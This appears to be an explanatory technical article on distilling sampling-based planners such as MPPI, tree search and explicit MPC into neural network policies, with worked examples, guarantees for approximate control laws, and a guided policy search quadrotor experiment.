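# Distilling sampling-based planners into policies, and where the optimization then resides

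## Planners, policies and distillation

A planner chooses what to do next by generating candidate actions or plans, predicting with a model where each one leads, scoring the outcomes against an objective and acting on the best. Planners steer robots and play board games, and they have to repeat the whole calculation at every decision. A policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action, in a single pass. Engineers can use a planner's choices as data to train a policy that reproduces them. They call this distillation, or amortization, because the planning computation then happens during training instead of during use.

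*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) distills a planner into a network for a robot hand that turns a cube to a requested orientation. The planner compares 1,024 candidate motions each time it plans, which takes about 134 milliseconds. The network, trained on the planner's choices, takes 21.8 milliseconds but misses the target more often. It is unclear from these results whether the network still does some optimization by comparing motions internally, or has only learned which motions the planner usually picks.

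### One step of planning

In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used a planner to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, and their car illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information about the present that the planner needs. For the car, it is seven numbers giving position, heading, roll, forward and sideways speed, and rate of turn. An *action* is a setting of the steering and throttle. The *model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state; the team fitted theirs to half an hour of human driving. The *cost* is a number assigned to each state, and it is high for bad states such as a collision with a barrier. A plan's cost is the sum over the states it passes through, often with an extra term for the final state. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, uses reward instead,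 which is cost with the sign reversed. The *horizon* is how far ahead the planner predicts, which is two or three seconds for the car.

Model predictive control (MPC) combines these. At each step, the controller observes the current state, searches for a sequence of actions with a low total cost up to the horizon, and carries out only the first action. It discards the rest of the plan and replans from the car's actual state at the next step, which corrects for the bumpy track and for a model that is never quite right.

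That leaves the problem of finding a good sequence. The crudest way is random shooting: sample many sequences, keep the cheapest. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, as Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, points out. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the method in the car, averages over its samples instead of picking one. An update goes like this:

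1. Take a nominal sequence of actions, normally what remains of the previous plan.
2. Make many noisy copies of it by adding a random perturbation to every action.
3. Run each copy through the model to the horizon and add up its cost, S.
4. Give each copy a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to one. The constant λ is the temperature.
5. Shift the nominal sequence by the weighted average of the perturbations.

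Suppose three copies have costs of 10, 11 and 14, and the temperature is 1. Their weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the copies change the first steering command by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, the weighted average changes it by about +0.12. At a temperature of 10, the same costs give weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, which is close to a plain average. At a temperature near zero, the lowest-cost copy gets nearly all the weight.

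The car then executes the first action, and the rest of the sequence becomes the next nominal plan. Williams and colleagues also centered under one percent of the samples on zero instead of the old plan, so that the car could recover when a hard knock had made the old plan useless. Sampling 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds, 40 times a second, requires about 4.8 million model queries per second, which the team could manage only by running the samples in parallel on a graphics processor.

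Unlike MPPI, the cross-entropy method averages only a fixed number of the best samples, with equal weights. It usually then fits a new sampling distribution to those samples and repeats the round. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual planner for board games, builds a tree of individual moves instead of sampling whole plans. Each simulation follows branches that look valuable, that a policy network rates highly, or that the search has seldom visited. The search then chooses a move based on how often it visited each one.

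### Training a network on the planner's choices

Distillation is ordinary supervised learning. The planner picks an action in each of many states, and the network is trained to give those actions high probability in those states. He and colleagues paired each of 54,000 recorded states of the hand and cube with 24 goal orientations, and used the planner to choose a motion for each pair inside a learned model. This gave 1.3 million labeled examples with no further use of the robot. In simulated trials, they counted how often each controller brought the cube within a given angle of its goal.

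| Tolerance | Planner | Distilled policy | Network trained without the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 rad (46°) | 96.1% | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| 0.6 rad (34°) | 91.4% | 72.7% | 53.9% |
| 0.4 rad (23°) | 72.7% | 40.6% | 25.8% |

The network in the last column learned from the same recorded interaction, relabeled with the orientations the cube happened to reach, so the planner's labels do seem to have helped. The raw policy, meaning the trained network acting alone, still does worse than the planner. This difference, called the planner-policy gap, widens from 9 percentage points at the loosest tolerance to 32 at the tightest. The network gets the cube roughly into place, but the planner is better at the last few degrees.

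The gap between planner and policy varies by task. In *MODIP* (2026), the planner performed much better than its own policy in a simulated running task and two kitchen-manipulation tasks, but barely better in two other locomotion tasks where the policy was already strong. The gap can have several causes. The planner's labels may be poor, or the network may fit them badly. In *Amortized Feedback Planning*, Huh (2026) found that giving distilled policies a richer function class narrowed some of their deficits against a rival method. Small errors may also carry the policy into states that the planner never labeled. A planner can still choose suitable actions there if its model remains accurate. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), many systems keep running the planner at deployment even after distilling it, and one that replaced the planner entirely cut computation by a factor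 of 100 or more but had no fallback in unfamiliar states.

To compare a network's choices with a planner's, researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Say a planner goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while an untrained network gives each 0.5. Then KL(planner‖network) is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits, if the logarithm is to base 2). Swap the two and the answer is 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

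The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters in training too. Minimizing KL(planner‖network) amounts to the supervised learning described above, and it penalizes the network most for giving low probability to actions the planner takes. If the planner passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and the network can express only a single bell curve of steering angles, the best fit covers both sides and peaks in the middle, pointing at the obstacle. Minimizing KL(network‖planner) instead penalizes the network for giving probability to actions the planner avoids, so the network can fit just one side.

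### What a trained network might compute

A network that reproduces a chess planner's moves could use learned responses, look-ahead or internal search. With *learned responses*, it goes straight from features of the present position to a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might play purely because of how it looks on the board. With *look-ahead*, the network represents a move it may make two turns from now, and that representation helps determine the present move. Look-ahead requires only one line of play. *Internal search* requires at least two candidates, some estimate of how each would score, and a choice that depends on the comparison. Alignment researchers call a network that searches this way using an objective represented inside it a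 mesa-optimizer. In external search, by contrast, a hand-written program does the comparing and calls the network for suggestions.

Good play doesn't show whether a network searches internally or relies on learned responses, since a large enough table of positions and moves would play just as well in the positions it contains. Changing the objective is a slightly more informative test. A planner's behavior changes as soon as it is given a new cost function, whereas a set of learned responses stays the same. But a network that searched internally for one fixed objective would also fail this test, so failure is only weak evidence that a network doesn't search.

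Researchers therefore look inside the network with probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact, such as a future move, from the network's internal activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, but nobody would say that the model plans.

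They ask for causal evidence instead. The internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit. In their example, a language model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". When they switched off the features representing the planned word, the models they tested became less likely to write "an". Activation patching also tests for causation, by replacing part of the network's activity with activity recorded on a slightly altered input and checking whether the output changes.

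Internal search requires stronger evidence than look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested for look-ahead along one line of play, not for a comparison of lines. To show a comparison, one would want to find two candidates represented at once, then damage one and see the choice move to the other. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that kind of switch in the same chess network. This suggests search, but a network with two competing learned responses might also switch, so one would also want to find the candidates' scores and show that changing a score changes the choice. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists further signs for game-playing agents: plans that improve over successive internal steps, inferior routes that the agent revises, and several partial plans growing in parallel.

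Language models write out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell what selects their moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing tic-tac-toe wrote out a conditional plan to force a win and then made an optimal move, but it miscounted the pieces on the board. On another board it described one empty square when there were six, and again moved optimally. The written reasoning probably did not produce those moves. Even when a network does look ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override look-ahead.

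### Measuring how much a planner optimizes

"Optimization pressure" is a loose name for how strongly a process moves choices away from some default and toward ones that score high on an objective. It can be measured in at least three ways. One is the gain in value, which is how much higher the planner's choices score, on average, than the default policy's. Another is the KL divergence of the planner's choices from the default. The third is the amount of computation used, which for MPPI grows as the number of samples times the length of the horizon times the computation per model call.

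Honda shows that the distribution MPPI aims at minimizes expected cost divided by the temperature, plus the KL divergence from a prior distribution over actions. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces expected cost but increases divergence from the prior. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) proves a similar result for tree search, where the visit counts approximately maximize estimated value minus λ times a KL divergence between the policy network's action probabilities and the search's. λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, so more computation weakens the penalty for departing from the network's probabilities. With two actions and the search's exploration constant set to 1, λ is 0.26 after 10 simulations and 0.03 after 1,000.

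Still, divergence from the default policy and the cost saved can disagree badly. If a default policy crashes 1% of the time, at a cost of 1,000, and otherwise incurs no cost, removing the crash saves 10 on average and requires a divergence of only 0.01 nats. If the default instead tosses a coin between two actions whose costs differ by 0.1, always choosing the better one requires 0.69 nats and saves only 0.05 on average. The amount of computation may not track either measure, because a planner can use thousands of samples and still choose what the default would have chosen. It may also find plans that appear to have low cost only because the model is wrong. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) cites settings in which predicting further ahead hurt performance because model errors accumulated.

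Distillation affects each measure of optimization differently. A good distilled policy keeps most of the planner's gain in value but uses very little computation per decision. Its divergence depends on the default policy used for comparison. The divergence from the untrained network may be large, but if the distilled policy becomes the new default, a planner that agrees with it shows almost no divergence, even though the behavior has not changed.

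So it matters what the planner still adds after training. Hamrick and colleagues studied this in MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans by tree search in a learned model. They scored performance on a scale where a randomly initialized policy was 0% and full MuZero was 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to compute those targets raised the median to 68.5%, so the network had evidently learned some of what search contributed. The scores don't show what form that contribution takes in the network, which leaves a second question for any distilled policy about what the network computes when it chooses an action.

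## A control law computed in advance: explicit MPC

Both questions have exact answers for MPC problems with a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost. In these problems, a stored formula replaces the planner with no loss. A linear model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and action. The constraints are limits such as a maximum force, and the cost adds up squared deviations from a target.

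*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) gives an algorithm that solves such a problem for every state at once, before the controller runs. The solution is a *piecewise affine* function, which divides the possible states into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the best action is a fixed linear function of the state plus a constant. At run time, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's formula. Engineers call this explicit MPC. Bemporad (2000) pointed out in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* that the controller keeps all the stability and performance properties of MPC, because it returns the same action as the planner in every state.

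The pieces come from the constraints. Suppose we know which limits the best plan reaches in some state. Those limits become equations, the others drop out, and the remaining problem is to minimize a quadratic function subject to linear equations. Setting its derivatives to zero gives more linear equations, so the solution is affine in the state. The same formula holds for every state where the best plan reaches the same limits, and those states form one region. In a neighboring region the best plan reaches a different set of limits, so the formula changes.

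### A worked example

Take a state x that is a single number. The next state is x + u, the action u must lie between −1 and 1, and the planner looks one step ahead with the cost u² + (x + u)². This penalizes both large actions and ending up far from zero. The derivative with respect to u is 2u + 2(x + u), which is zero at u = −x/2. If −x/2 falls outside the limits, the nearest limit is best. So the whole law is:

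- u = 1 when x is below −2
- u = −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2
- u = −1 when x is above 2

At x = 1 the law gives −0.5, and at x = 3 it gives −1. A planner that tries out actions and compares their costs reaches the same answers. The last column below uses a different cost, u² + 4(x + u)², which puts more weight on reaching zero.

| Action u | Cost at x = 1 | Cost at x = 3 | New cost at x = 1 |
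|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | **5.00** | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | 0.68 | 5.48 | **0.80** |
| −0.5 | **0.50** | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 12.50 | 9.25 |

MPPI's answers are slightly less exact because it averages its samples. With a large number of samples spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, it returns −0.50 at x = 1 but −0.96 at x = 3. At x = 3 the best action is the limit, −1, so every sample lies on the same side of it and the average falls short. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 brings the answer to −0.995. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) notes that this kind of bias disappears only as the temperature goes to zero. For smooth problems without limits, *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) found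 that the error shrinks with the square of the scale of the uncertainty.

A lower temperature requires more samples. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) analyzes this tradeoff. In the example, at a temperature of 0.01, only samples within about 0.005 of the limit get much weight, and only two or three out of 1,000 would land there. The stored law gives exactly −1 without sampling, so for this fixed cost function it is both faster and more accurate than the sampling planner.

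Under the new cost, the derivative is zero at u = −0.8x, and u reaches its limits at x = ±1.25. A planner needs only the new cost function to choose u = −0.8 at x = 1. The stored law keeps returning −0.5, at a cost of 1.25 instead of 0.80, until somebody recomputes it. The formula −x/2 contains no cost function, and the original one can't be recovered from it, since (u + x/2)² would have given the same law. The controller finds the right region by comparing the state with the region boundaries, without comparing any actions.

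At x = 3, though, the old law and the new planner both output −1. They agree wherever x is at least 2 or at most −2, so anyone who tested the controller only in those states would wrongly conclude that it had adapted to the new cost. A test that changes the objective is informative only in states where the optimal action differs between the old and new objectives.

A stored law can also pass the test without searching. If the cost is u² + w(x + u)², the best action before clipping is −wx/(1 + w). A controller could store this formula and take w as an input. It would then adjust immediately to any new w, but not to a cost of a different form. The cube-turning network in the previous section also takes its goal as an input, so its ability to reach different goals is not evidence that it compares motions internally.

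### How the number of regions grows

With one action and two limits, the action is at the lower limit, at the upper limit or in between, which gives three regions. Over a horizon of N steps there are up to 3^N combinations, many of which never occur. If the planner in the example minimizes the total cost over two steps, the law has five regions instead of the possible nine, with boundaries at ±5/3 and ±3, and the middle formula changes from −0.5x to −0.6x.

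Real problems have more state variables, and those variables are constrained too. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, computed 115 regions for a system with two state variables and a horizon of ten steps. For two masses on springs, with four state variables and a horizon of seven, Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, report 2,317 regions, which take 691.9 kilobytes to store. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. For a larger chain of masses, with twelve state variables, three actions and a horizon of twenty, Li and You found the explicit solution impractical to compute.

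Finding the right region also becomes a problem. A tree over the region boundaries speeds up the search, but Karg and Lucia could not compute such trees for horizons of three or more steps in their examples.

### Networks in place of the table

Neural networks suit these laws because many of them are piecewise affine themselves. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Two such units reproduce the law in the example exactly:

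u = −1 + max(0, 1 − x/2) − max(0, −1 − x/2).

*Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) proves that networks of HardTanh units, each of which clips its input to between −1 and 1, can represent any linear MPC law exactly, usually with far fewer layers and neurons than ReLU networks need.

Karg and Lucia proved that ReLU networks can also represent these laws exactly. Any piecewise affine function is the difference of two convex ones, and each convex one is the maximum of several affine functions. A narrow network can compute that maximum one layer at a time. The network may need as many layers as there are affine functions, so an exact copy of a complicated law can still be large. But deep networks are promising as approximations, because the number of regions a network can produce grows exponentially with its depth while the memory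 it needs grows only linearly.

For the two masses, a network with six layers of six neurons used 1.93 kilobytes, less than 0.3% of the memory for the exact law. It took 1.5% longer on average than the exact law to bring the masses to rest. A network with a single layer and slightly more memory took 12.5% longer, so the depth evidently helped. These averages don't reflect some failures, since the deep network stayed within all the constraints from only 97.7% as many starting states as the exact controller.

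A network can also carry out the optimization instead of storing its results. *Mapping back and forth between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Baldivieso-Monasterios and Valmorbida, 2024) shows that linear MPC is exactly equivalent to an *implicit* network, whose output is found by solving an equation instead of applying a fixed series of layers. It also gives a way to unravel the implicit network into an ordinary one, so the same control law can be computed either by solving a problem at each step or by a fixed calculation.

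### Guarantees for an approximate law

Even a small error matters when the best action is at a limit, so Li and You train the network on a slightly tightened version of the law, which leaves room for error. They also derive the first explicit bounds on how large a ReLU network has to be to guarantee that the controlled system stays within its limits and settles near the target. The bounds are very loose. For the system with 115 regions, one network size that satisfies them has about 10¹⁵ parameters, yet a trained network with 177 parameters was enough. A check with an optimizer over the whole operating region proved that this network's actions, which range from −1 to 1, never differ from those of the tightened law by more than 1.43 × 10⁻⁵.

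Most physical systems are nonlinear, and their MPC laws are generally not piecewise affine. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extend the idea of a guarantee to such systems and try it on a simulated chemical reactor. The state consists of four concentrations, and the controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per liter. The method treats the network's error as a disturbance:

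1. Choose the largest error to allow, here 0.05, a tenth of the range of the action.
2. Design an MPC controller with constraints tight enough to remain safe under any disturbance of that size.
3. Bound how fast the MPC action and the network's output can change as the state changes. The bounds here were 3.15 and 3.5 units of action per unit of state.
4. Solve the MPC problem at enough states that every state has a solved one nearby, and train the network until its error at all of these is below 0.01.

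The gap can widen by at most 3.15 + 3.5 = 6.65 per unit of distance from a solved state. Keeping the total error below 0.05 requires every state to be within (0.05 − 0.01)/6.65 ≈ 0.006 of a solved one. Covering the operating region at this density required solving 6,417,883 problems.

The trained network has three layers of 32 neurons. Alsmeier and colleagues ran it from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each. The network's largest error was 0.00086, below the 0.05 allowed, and it violated no constraints. It took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC solver, which took 20.73 milliseconds on the same processor.

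If the method's conditions hold, the planner's guarantees also apply to the network with probability one: a system that starts in a state with a safe plan always has one afterwards, and it settles near its target. But the conditions are hard to check completely. The team estimated the bound of 3.15 numerically at 10,000 points instead of proving it. The nearby solved state must also lie in the same smooth part of the MPC law, and dense coverage alone doesn't ensure that. The successful runs are good evidence that the controller works, but they don't prove that every condition holds.

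The computation done in advance is also considerable. At 20.73 milliseconds each, 6.4 million solutions take about 37 hours on one processor thread. The reactor needs a decision only every half minute, so the network would have to run for about six years to save as much computation as its labels required. The speed matters much more in a machine like the one in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), where the controller has one millisecond per decision. Exact MPC consistently missed that deadline and the network met it. The number of problems to solve also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the spacing multiplies the number of problems by sixteen. If the operators wanted different concentrations in the reactor, they would have to solve the problems again, because this network, like the stored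 law in the example, has only one target built in.

### Simple dynamics with complicated policies

The reactor's control law was smooth enough for a small network. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a problem with very simple dynamics where a small, shallow network is not enough. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 doubles the state and drops any whole-number part, which shifts the binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^(−H), where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The reward is 1 whenever the state's first binary digit is 1, and taking action 1 subtracts a small penalty. For either action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces.

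Adding 2^(−H) flips the digit in place H, which reaches the front and begins to matter only H steps after the decision. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 if digit H + 1 of the present state is 0. That digit alternates as the state moves from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about two million for H = 20.

Approximating the policy doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward still needs a number of pieces exponential in H, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many neurons. A planner avoids this because it stores only the dynamics and computes their consequences from the current state. If it looks k steps ahead and then uses a stored value function, that function needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, so each additional step of planning halves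 what has to be stored. But a planner that tries every sequence of k actions must compare 2^k of them, so it saves memory by doing more computation at each decision.

This limits distillation into a small network that does little computation at run time, because such a network can't fit the planner's labels, however good they are. A deeper network might fit them, since with about H layers it could carry out the doublings one after another and read off the digit. It would also be computing at run time, but without comparing actions, and that difference matters for the argument that compression favors internal search. Dong and colleagues tried a related deep design, built from repeated planning steps, and found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

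The construction is artificial, but the gap between dynamics and policy also appears elsewhere. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves that a broad class of problems has simple dynamics and rewards but an optimal value function that requires exponentially large circuits of fixed depth. Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 problems at random, with a horizon of ten and at most four pieces in the dynamics, and 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to produce more jagged dynamics, 68.7% had more than 1,000. On one such problem, whose best policy had 765 pieces, a value network with 16,384 hidden neurons never got close to the best reward, but adding three steps of planning to a learned value network was enough to reach it.

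The same limit did not appear in realistic tasks. In simulated humanoid control, robot-arm manipulation and turning a cube in a robot hand, sufficiently large networks with enough training matched the best known performance, and planning on top of them no longer helped. If that holds more widely, a gap between planner and policy in such tasks probably comes more from the labels or the training than from what the network can represent.

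## A quadrotor network taught by a planner: guided policy search

Even a large enough network can fail to match its planner, because the planner's labels may cover the wrong states or depend on information the network never receives. Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015) faced both problems in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, where they trained a network to fly a simulated quadrotor past obstacles. During training, an MPC planner that knew the quadrotor's exact position flew it, while the network had to learn to fly using only laser readings and motion sensors. Their method, guided policy search, trains the network to imitate the planner and also changes the planner's choices to ones the network can imitate.

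### Errors that compound

When a network learns only from the planner's own flights, its first small mistake takes the drone into states where it has few training labels. Its next mistake is then likely to be larger and take the drone further off course.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound how much the network's total cost can exceed the expert's. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The excess cost is then at most T²ε. Roughly, there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each one can raise the cost of up to T remaining steps. For a flight of 150 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 22.5, even though a network that stayed on the expert's path would average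 only 0.15 mistakes per flight. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds in general.

Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects labels in the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Record the expert's actions along its own trajectories and train a network on them.
2. Let the network act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
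4. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones and train the next network on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the network that does best on validation data.

The expert can be a person or a program. When Ross and his coauthors applied DAgger to Super Mario Bros., a near-optimal planner supplied the labels.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the best network's total cost is at most

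J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant,

where J(expert) is the expert's total cost. ε_N is the error of the best policy that the network could represent, measured over the states from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert that recovers within a few steps keeps u small, so the extra cost grows with T instead of T². With u = 5 and the same error rate, uTε_N is 0.75 for the 150-step flight. But if one wrong action can crash the drone, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

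DAgger has two drawbacks for a drone. Step 2 puts a half-trained network in control of the aircraft. And if the planner's actions depend on something the network can't observe, ε_N stays large however much data the rounds collect, because the expert's labels are fixed.

### The planners in guided policy search

*Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (Levine, 2013) used the first version of guided policy search, also from 2013, to train a simulated two-legged walker. Most patterns of joint torques make the walker fall, so trial and error alone rarely finds anything worth learning from. An optimizer therefore starts from a demonstration of successful walking and builds a distribution of similar trajectories with high reward. The policy imitates samples from this distribution, then improves by reinforcement learning on the same samples, weighted by how likely the current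 policy is to produce them.

A second version by Levine and Koltun dropped the weighting and alternated between trajectory optimization and ordinary supervised learning. *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (Levine and Abbeel, 2014) replaced the known model with local linear models fitted to trial runs. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) extended the method to a network that turns camera images into motor torques.

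The optimizers in these versions use derivatives to improve one trajectory at a time, rather than sampling plans as MPPI does. Differential dynamic programming, and the closely related iterative LQG that Zhang and colleagues used for the quadrotor, approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic near that trajectory. Working backward from the last step, they calculate the best correction to each action as a linear function of the state. They then run the corrected trajectory forward through the model and start again from the result. Guided policy search does draw samples from the finished solution, but only as training data for the network. Chebotar, Schaal and colleagues (2016) later substituted a path integral optimizer, which is related to MPPI and searches by sampling, and used it for opening doors and for picking up and placing objects.

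### Making the planner and the network agree

Zhang and colleagues write the whole task as one constrained problem:

minimize E_p[Σ ℓ(x_t, u_t)] subject to p(u_t|x_t) = π_θ(u_t|x_t) at every step t.

Here x is the state, u the action and ℓ the cost. The planner's controller is p, and π_θ is the network with weights θ. The planner must find low-cost trajectories on which the network would act the same way. If the two agree exactly, the network's cost equals the planner's and no errors compound.

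Solving for both at once is hard, so the algorithm alternates. In the planner's turn the network stays fixed, and the planner minimizes

expected cost − λu + ν KL(planner‖network).

The last term is a penalty, with weight ν, for actions that the network is unlikely to take. When the network is updated, the planner stays fixed and supervised learning minimizes ν KL(network‖planner) plus λ times the network's average action. The algorithm then adjusts λ, a Lagrange multiplier that pushes the two average actions together. If the planner's average action is higher than the network's, λ falls, which shifts the planner toward lower actions and the network toward higher ones. λ keeps falling until the averages match.

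For example, suppose two situations, A and B, produce identical sensor readings. The cost of action u is (u − 1)² in A and 4(u + 1)² in B, so the planner alone would choose +1 in A and −1 in B. The network has to choose the same action in both. If it imitates the two labels with equal weight, it settles on 0, at an average cost of 2.5. The best shared action is −0.6, at an average cost of 1.6.

Let the planner and the network both output bell curves with a variance of 1. The KL divergence is then half the squared distance between their centers. With ν = 2 and everything starting at zero, guided policy search goes like this:

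| Iteration | Planner in A | Planner in B | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.65 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.53 |
| Limit | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Without the multipliers, the process would stall with the planner at 0.38 and −0.85 and the network at −0.23, at an average cost of 1.94. The KL penalty pulls the planner toward the network, but the pull weakens as they get closer, and the planner's own cost keeps them from matching. The multipliers keep growing until the planner and the network match.

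So the planner and the network adapt to each other. In situation A, the planner ends up with a cost of 2.56 when it could have achieved zero. The planner-policy gap closes completely, but only because the planner gets worse. A small gap after guided policy search is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned everything the planner could do on its own. The penalized objective has the same form as the one Honda derives for MPPI, with the network as the prior.

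### The quadrotor experiment

Earlier versions of guided policy search computed a controller for the whole trajectory offline and then ran it, which is dangerous for a drone if the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues added MPC to correct for model errors during the flight. Each iteration has five stages:

1. Iterative LQG computes a full 7.5-second trajectory offline from each starting position, using the penalized objective.
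2. MPC flies the drone with a shorter horizon. Its cost function favors states that the offline solution would probably visit and actions that the network would probably take.
3. The network trains on the planner's actions, paired with the sensor readings from the same moments.
4. The algorithm fits a linear approximation of the network around each trajectory. The planner needs this because it has no model of the sensors, so it can't work out what the network would do in a state the drone hasn't reached.
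5. The multipliers and penalty weights change to bring the two closer.

The offline stage is needed because a short horizon is not enough to get around obstacles. The network never controls the drone during training.

The planner's state has 13 numbers for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The network receives 40 numbers. Ten are the planner's state without position, and the other 30 are distances from laser rangefinders, which fan out across the 180 degrees in front of the drone and reach 5 meters. The network has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and outputs four rotor speeds, so it has about 3,400 parameters.

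Zhang and colleagues trained one set of networks to pass a single cylinder and another to fly down a straight hallway, for five iterations each. With four flights from each starting position, training took 360 flights for the cylinder and 120 for the hallway. They then tested the first set in an endless forest of randomly placed cylinders and the second in a winding hallway.

They also gave the planner wrong models of the drone. In one condition, the drone was 50 grams (3.3%) heavier than the model assumed. In another, the two rotors on one side had an 8% error in speed. In a third, they rounded every model parameter to one significant digit. They compared the full method with two simpler variants. One ran the offline controller without replanning. The other used MPC with the original task cost instead of the cost based on the offline solution, plus the penalty and multipliers. The table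 gives the average flight time of the trained networks in seconds, over 20 test flights each.

| Test course and model error | Offline only | MPC, task cost | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, no error | **56.9** | 35.8 | 53.4 |
| Forest, extra mass | 11.3 | 6.9 | **34.4** |
| Forest, rotor error | 60.0 | 56.1 | **95.7** |
| Forest, rounded parameters | did not finish | 20.8 | **60.5** |
| Hallway, no error | **46.2** | 35.2 | 35.2 |
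| Hallway, extra mass | 21.7 | 15.7 | **31.8** |
| Hallway, rotor error | 26.0 | **51.1** | 28.5 |
| Hallway, rounded parameters | did not finish | 9.9 | **55.2** |

The clearest result is that the full method never crashed during training. With the rotor error, the offline variant crashed 46 times at the cylinder and 76 times in the hallway, and with rounded parameters it crashed too often to complete training.

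The flight times are more mixed. The full method's networks flew longest in five of the eight conditions. With an accurate model, the offline variant did slightly better in the forest and somewhat better in the hallway, but neither difference means much because single flights often varied by 20 seconds or more. In the hallway with the rotor error, MPC with the task cost beat the full method by 22.6 seconds. Chance variation in the test flights probably doesn't explain that gap, but chance variation in training might. In the forest, the full method's network flew for 95.7 seconds with faulty rotors and only 53.4 with good ones, and a rotor fault is unlikely to have helped. Flight times are available only for the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how far they fell short of the planner on these courses.

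Still, networks trained on 7.5-second flights past one cylinder could fly through a forest for about a minute, so they were not repeating the planner's trajectories.

The network can't have been running the planner's computation either, because it lacked the planner's inputs. The planner is given the drone's position and the locations of the obstacles. Its cost function penalizes flying at the wrong height, but the network has no height reading and no memory from which to estimate one, so it could not score a plan as the planner does. The lasers measure distances to nearby obstacles, and in principle a network could use these to compare a few maneuvers, but two layers of 40 units leave little room for that. Learned responses to the laser readings seem enough to explain the flights. The target speed isn't an input to the network, so a new target would require retraining.

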